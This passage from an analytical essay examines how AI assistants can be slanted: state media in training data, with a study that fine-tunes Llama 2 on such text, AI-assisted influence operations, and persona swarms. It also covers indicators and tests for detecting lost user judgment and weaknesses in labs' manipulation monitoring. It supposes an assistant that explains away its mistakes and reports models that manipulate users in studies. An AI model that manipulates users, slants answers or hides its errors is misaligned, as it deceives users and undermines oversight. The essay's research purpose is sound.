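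Disclosure would help in a case like Grok's, where a few lines of text caused the problem. It helps less when a government steers the answers, because the government can also forbid disclosure. Disclosure also can't reveal influences on the answers that nobody at the company chose.

### State media in the training data

Vox's *The hidden way dictatorships are shaping what AI tells you* (2026), by Eric Levitz, reports research suggesting that authoritarian governments may influence ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without trying. These governments can't give orders to the companies that make the assistants, but the models learn from text on the internet, and in some languages the state writes or controls much of it.

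In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they were trained on it.

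To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model, on more of it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges who did not know which answer was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of cases.

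The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more pro-government models' answers were in the local language compared with English. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers found much the same when they repeated them with newer models.

The evidence is strongest for Llama 2, because the researchers controlled what it was trained on. For commercial models, state media is a likely cause but not the only possible one. Censorship also removes critical posts by ordinary people, so a model trained on what remains could favour a government even with no state news in its training data.

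Speakers of small languages may be especially exposed to state influence on AI answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China. A Uyghur speaker who distrusts Chinese newspapers might reasonably trust an American chatbot more, without knowing that it was trained partly on the same newspapers.

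Propagandists now have a reason to publish material meant to influence AI answers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit the sites, and the researchers think they are meant mainly for programs that collect AI training data. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, reports that a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Neither account shows how much AI assistants' answers changed.

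### Influence campaigns that use AI

Schroeder and colleagues are more worried about AI that poses as people. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Suppose a woman reads doubts about the electoral commission from a local farmer, a left-wing student and a retired judge. She may take their agreement as strong evidence, even though one operator runs all three personas. Over months, a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view.

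Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of earlier influence operations, which needed people to write and schedule everything. They present this as something that may happen, and acknowledge that the best-known campaign before generative AI achieved little. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Russian Internet Research Agency's posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

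The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 still relied heavily on people. One was a Russian campaign that ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the organisation's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for fake audio.

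Some of the fakes spread widely. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The recording circulated during protests in May, and the government denied the claim. In another fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians.

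The other campaign was Iranian and invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper (Mina 2026, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*). The campaign also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. It therefore had much less success imitating ordinary users, as a swarm would, than getting articles past editors.

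OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact. None of the campaigns in its first such report, in 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. But the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether anyone believes it. The Bolivian government's denial shows that officials thought the recording might alarm people, and it may also have made more people aware of the recording. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can produce more and better propaganda but that its effect on public opinion remains in question.

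Neither campaign was a swarm. OpenAI said both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Swarms could still exist, since a good one would be hard to recognise and its operators could use open models that no company monitors.

### Concealment, co-optation and exposure

An informational autocrat hides what he is doing and pays the people who could expose him. China's system fits this only partly. The rules are public and refusals are easy to see, but answers that change the subject or leave things out hide the censorship from users. The companies know what they have removed, but they have a reason to keep quiet because they need the regulator's approval to stay in business, which is more like a threat than a bribe.

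The American order openly states what the government wants. But its use of contracts somewhat resembles the way Orbán's government withheld advertising from critical radio stations. Even without written instructions, a company that depends on federal sales has a reason to avoid annoying the administration on matters the order doesn't mention.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, the ruler has to spend part of his budget silencing the informed minority. The Russian campaign in Latin America hid its origins but had little need to pay for silence, because its staff had nothing to reveal. State media absorbed through an AI model's training data requires even less silencing. Nobody at an American AI company has to know about it, users have no reason to suspect it, and hardly anyone finds out until researchers look for it.

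Concealment also let campaigns run longer. Users caught Grok's strangest answers almost immediately, but the Iranian campaign's articles appeared from July 2025 until October 2026. Another Russian front, the International Burke Institute, registered its website in February 2025, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed it eighteen months later. The institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

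OpenAI could investigate these campaigns because their operators had typed their plans into ChatGPT. The Russians in Latin America also used it for reports that discussed wages and whom to hire or fire. Outsiders have no comparable access to the instructions OpenAI gives its own models, so if the company were slanting answers, they would have to detect it from the answers alone or hear about it from an employee.

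## Which early warning signs can be observed

A man who has stopped checking his assistant's tax advice may not learn that it has got worse until the tax office fines him. An early warning indicator has to change before then, while he can still go back to checking or find another adviser.

A controller who slants an assistant should leave the same traces as an informational autocrat, such as hidden control over information, payments to critics and a public that thinks better of him than the informed minority does. Reliance that grows out of convenience needs no deception, so it should show up in how people respond to wrong advice, how well they work without the assistant and how hard it would be for them to stop using it. If institutions stop needing people, this should eventually show up in tax and employment statistics.

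The timings in this table are judgments based on how each mechanism works, not measurements.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Measured now? | How early it would move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap between experts' and users' views | how much more reliable users think an assistant is than its testers do | survey researchers, testers | no regular comparison | early, if answers get worse where users can't see it | experts' stricter standards |
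| undisclosed steering | slant that a controller has not announced | the controller; auditors can infer some of it | in occasional audits | very early, before users change their minds | training data, ordinary caution |
| payments or access that silence critics | what critics would lose by speaking out | companies, governments, the critics | hardly | early | normal research funding and partnerships |
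| concentration | how much news and advice comes from the same few models | companies, market researchers | for assistants, but rarely for the models behind them | early, perhaps years before any harm | one product being better |
| acceptance of wrong advice | share of planted errors that people follow | companies, researchers with their own assistants | in one-off experiments | early | harder errors, low stakes |
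| performance without AI | how well people do the same task alone | employers, hospitals, schools | in a few studies | after people lose practice, but before a profession loses the skill | annoyance at losing the tool |
| cost of leaving | time, money and quality lost by switching or going without | users, companies | hardly | fairly late | the assistant being very useful |
| governments' dependence on citizens | share of revenue, work and security that citizens could withhold | finance ministries, statistical offices | in separate statistics | late | oil prices, ageing, tax reform |

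### Turning the mechanisms into measurements

Guriev and Treisman's comparison of how educated people and others rate press freedom could be adapted to assistants. Researchers could ask professional testers and ordinary users how many of an assistant's next 100 answers about a topic such as pensions will contain a serious error or omission, and auditors could then count how many do. If the testers say 10, the users say 3 and the true number is 12, the users trust the assistant too much. The count is necessary because a gap between the two estimates doesn't show which group is wrong. A small gap is also ambiguous, since the groups may agree because the assistant is good, because everybody knows it is bad, or because the testers have come to trust it too much as well.

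Payments for silence leave records, as Montesinos's receipts did, but the public seldom sees them. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, the company dropped the condition and released most former employees from the promise. A useful indicator would be the number of such agreements and of researchers who depend on a company's grants or early access to its models. Most of these arrangements are harmless, and many outside tests would be impossible without access. It is more informative to measure how often critics lose their access or funding after publishing something unwelcome.

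Counting brands can understate how concentrated the market for AI assistants is. Suppose five assistants each have a fifth of the market, but four of them run on the same company's model. A standard measure adds up the squares of the market shares, and dividing 1 by the total gives the equivalent number of equal-sized competitors. The result is 5 when counted by brand, but 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5, when counted by model. Even different companies' models may make the same mistakes. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues recommend that public institutions run several models on identical inputs and compare the answers. This would reveal mistakes that only some of the models make, but not those they all make.

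How hard it is to leave an AI system is easiest to measure when people are forced to leave. For part of June 2026, a US export order kept Anthropic's customers from using its two most advanced models. Researchers could look at how much work heavy users finished that month and how many came back afterwards. Because other models were still available, this would mostly measure how hard it is to switch, and the effect of having no AI at all would be much harder to observe. Difficulty leaving is also not a warning sign by itself. An assistant may be hard to give up because it saves someone two hours a week, which is less worrying than if they can't take their files with them.

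Governments depend on citizens' taxes, work, military service and consent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that in the past, people who lost influence in one of these areas could often make up for it in another. For example, many democracies ended conscription without becoming noticeably less accountable, presumably because they still needed taxes and votes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all four kinds of dependence at once. The indicator should therefore track them together, and a fall in several would be much more alarming than a steep fall in one.

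Taxes and public employment are fairly easy to measure, but consent isn't, because high turnout and approval may themselves be the result of persuasion. Tax data also give a late warning, because by the time a government gets most of its money from a few AI companies, its citizens may have little left to bargain with.

Records of real use could be a more immediate indicator for individuals. Sharma and colleagues found that some users treated Claude as an authority over them, called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. These conversations, like those with vulnerable users, more often had potential for disempowerment, and the researchers think that both treating Claude as an authority and being vulnerable can indicate higher risk. But only Anthropic can calculate these indicators for Claude.

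### Why acceptance rates mislead

A company can most easily count how often users follow its assistant's advice, but this is very weak evidence of whether they are still judging that advice.

Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, and users accept 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. They follow its advice 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time. The table shows what happens when the adviser improves, then when users stop judging its advice, and then when the adviser gets worse again.

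| Situation | Adviser is right | Wrong advice accepted | All advice followed | Errors followed per 100 pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 80% | 30% | 78% | 6 |
| better adviser, same judgment | 95% | 30% | 87% | 1.5 |
| better adviser, judgment collapses | 95% | 80% | 89.5% | 4 |
| adviser gets worse again | 80% | 80% | 88% | 16 |

When users' judgment collapses, their acceptance rate rises by only 2.5 points, to 89.5%. A company couldn't tell what caused the rise, because users with unchanged judgment would accept the same share of advice if the adviser were right about 99% of the time.

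Results don't reveal the problem either. Users whose judgment has collapsed act on 4 errors per 100 pieces of advice, down from 6 at the start, so they have good reason to be satisfied. The damage appears only if the adviser gets worse, by accident or because its controller starts slanting the answers. These users then act on 16 errors per 100 where they would once have acted on 6, and their acceptance rate falls slightly.

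A company or researcher can observe the collapse directly by planting known mistakes and measuring the share that people accept, which jumps from 30% to 80%. A couple of dozen planted errors before and after would usually be enough to detect this. Reliably detecting the change from 87% to 89.5% would take about 2,600 decisions before and as many after, and the cause would still be unknown.

Airport software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and supervisors see how many the screeners catch. An employer could similarly test whether staff notice errors planted in contracts drafted by an AI assistant, provided that it corrected each error before anyone signed. Planting a wrong dose in advice to a patient would be indefensible. For such subjects, researchers could instead check how many people acted on the assistant's real mistakes, although they would miss any that nobody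 had discovered.

A test that plants errors in answers to see whether users catch them has to use errors like the ones people are worried about. Someone who catches a wrong sum may still accept a summary of a ballot measure that leaves out the measure's cost. Users who know that some answers are tests may also check more carefully than usual. That would spoil the measurement, though an employer might welcome the extra care.

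### Who is watching

Companies and regulators mostly watch what a model could do to people, and much less what is happening to the people who use it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026. Signatories send their assessments to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so users may never learn the results.

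Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its safety rules in September of that year. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so plausibly cause severe harm. Alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. For some other dangers, such as biological weapons, the company also tracks a lower level of significant but not severe harm, but it has no such level for manipulation. The April 2026 version still describes the critical level for manipulation as exploratory.

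Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a poor fit for a loss that happens in many small steps, none of which needs to be severe. It is also about people misusing Google's models, so it probably wouldn't detect Google slanting its own assistant. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend costlier security for manipulative models, partly because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The slower pace helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

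The testing behind the threshold is more impressive. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people's choices, for example about simulated investments or dietary supplements. They measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and how often these worked. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A model that passes a test about investments could therefore still fail one about elections, so a single manipulation score would be a bad indicator. Google DeepMind published the materials, so outsiders can run the same studies on other assistants.

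Google DeepMind was still testing for harmful manipulation in October 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long section on the subject, which includes tests by outsiders. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also examines manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But the trouble with Grok in 2025 came from instructions that xAI gave it, and a test of the model's capabilities would not have caught a change in those instructions.

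OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to track dangerous abilities. An early version listed persuasion among four tracked risks, but the version of 15 April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories that don't include it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to a forthcoming model whose hacking abilities might be critical.

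Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for possible severe risks that it doesn't yet track.

OpenAI's choice has some merit. The hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues hardly changed anyone's views, and laboratory scores for persuasiveness are a poor guide to what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's investigators also exposed the Russian and Iranian campaigns. But they look for customers who abuse ChatGPT, so their work doesn't show whether each new model is more persuasive than the last or whether ordinary users have stopped checking its answers. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it should still have to assess manipulation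 for the European regulator.

Having a threshold doesn't guarantee a cautious model, either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any attempt to bypass its restrictions. This measures only whether a model will make openly harmful arguments, which a controller who wants to flatter a government doesn't need.

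HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether AI assistants leave people in charge, for example by asking what the user wants, leaving important decisions to them and encouraging them to learn. The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate on average. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Language models write the users' questions and grade the answers, so anyone can repeat the test cheaply on a new model, but it can't show whether real users learned anything or made the decision themselves.

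Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want tests of whole institutions as well as models. For example, they propose simulating a public consultation to find out how many AI-written comments it could receive before officials could no longer tell what citizens want. Another simulation could show how the variety of opinions changes when most people use the same model. AI models would play the citizens, and their biases could affect the results, so researchers would have to check them against real behaviour. They also propose repeated testing after release and a way for organisations to share reports of near misses.

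The most practical suggestion may be that institutions keep a record of every AI-assisted decision. If a benefits office logged both the AI's recommendation and the official's decision, auditors could compare how often officials overruled the AI with how often officials caught planted errors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists monitoring the AI ecosystem and assessing downstream impacts among its research priorities, which suggests that much of this work was still at the research stage in July 2026.

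### Would the indicators have worked in Hungary?

Hungary under Orbán allows a rough test of the indicators that also apply to governments. The ones about money and ownership would have given a clear warning at the time to anyone tracking who owned and paid for the news. Orbán's government withheld advertising from critical radio stations, and in late 2018 friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, a deal the government then exempted from review by the competition authority. V-Dem's experts, who rate whole political systems, first classed the country as an autocracy in their 2020 report, ten years after Orbán took office.

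The same indicators would have been little help in predicting his defeat in 2026. Media ownership was still concentrated, and the electoral rules he had designed were still in place. The useful evidence was falling living standards, insiders changing sides, and polls by institutes not close to the government.

The government's dependence on its citizens probably changed little between 2012 and 2026, since it needed their taxes and work the whole time. A steady measure of that dependence would not have shown the slide at all, although it might have been a sign that voters still had some power to reverse it.

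The media indicators measured how hard it had become for voters to learn about the government's failures, but could not show whether voters would overcome this difficulty. An observer who took them as proof that Hungarians had permanently lost control would have been wrong. Hungary is also an easy test, because the right indicators are simple to pick once the outcome is known. An indicator of media concentration would also have flagged Italy, where Silvio Berlusconi owned the three largest private television channels and, as prime minister, had influence over the public broadcaster. He still lost the 2006 election and left office.

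### False alarms and measures that stop working

False alarms will be common if the danger is rare. Suppose 200 assistants are in use around the world and 4 of them are taking control away from their users. An indicator that catches three-quarters of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags a tenth of the others would flag 3 dangerous assistants and about 20 harmless ones. Regulators who acted on every alarm would make many good products worse, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

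Requiring two indicators to agree would help. If the second had the same error rates as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 2 dangerous and 2 harmless assistants would remain. But errors are often related. For example, when an assistant gets much better, users accept more of its advice and would lose more by leaving, so both figures rise for the same harmless reason. The evidence would be much stronger if users accepted more planted errors and an audit also found undisclosed slant, since better quality explains neither.

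Indicators may also stop working once those being measured have a stake in the results. Suppose regulators fined companies whose users accepted too many planted errors. A company could respond by helping users check answers, but it could also make the planted errors obvious or attach a warning to every answer. If the warnings cut users' acceptance of correct advice from 90% to 45%, and of wrong advice from 30% to 15%, users would catch more errors but lose half the benefit of the correct advice. Regulators would therefore also need to measure how often users accept correct advice. They would need outsiders to plant the errors, and they would have to keep changing the audit questions, because a company that knew the questions could make its assistant neutral only on those.

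AI can make an indicator unreliable even if nobody intends it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that officials have often taken a long, well-argued letter as a sign that a citizen cares and knows about an issue. When anyone can get such a letter from an assistant in seconds, it is no longer good evidence of either, even if every signature is genuine.

Indicators that depend on people noticing and reporting a problem are the least reliable. Suppose 1,000 people a month act on harmful advice from an assistant, 200 of them realise it and 50 complain. If the assistant gets better at explaining away its mistakes, so that only 40 of the 1,000 realise it, perhaps 10 will complain. Complaints have fallen by 80%, and the company may sincerely report that its product is safer. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave Claude better ratings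 than average. The gap between experts and users can also close misleadingly if the experts start to rely on the assistant they are supposed to judge, for instance by letting it grade its own answers.

Planted errors, audits against known facts and tests of unaided work can reveal problems that no user has noticed. They still need some people who can recognise a wrong answer without asking an AI assistant. A hospital or tax office could arrange this by having a few randomly chosen staff work without AI for a month at a time and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. It would lose some of the time the assistant saves, and the comparison would become less informative as more of the textbooks and guidance those staff consult came from the same few models.
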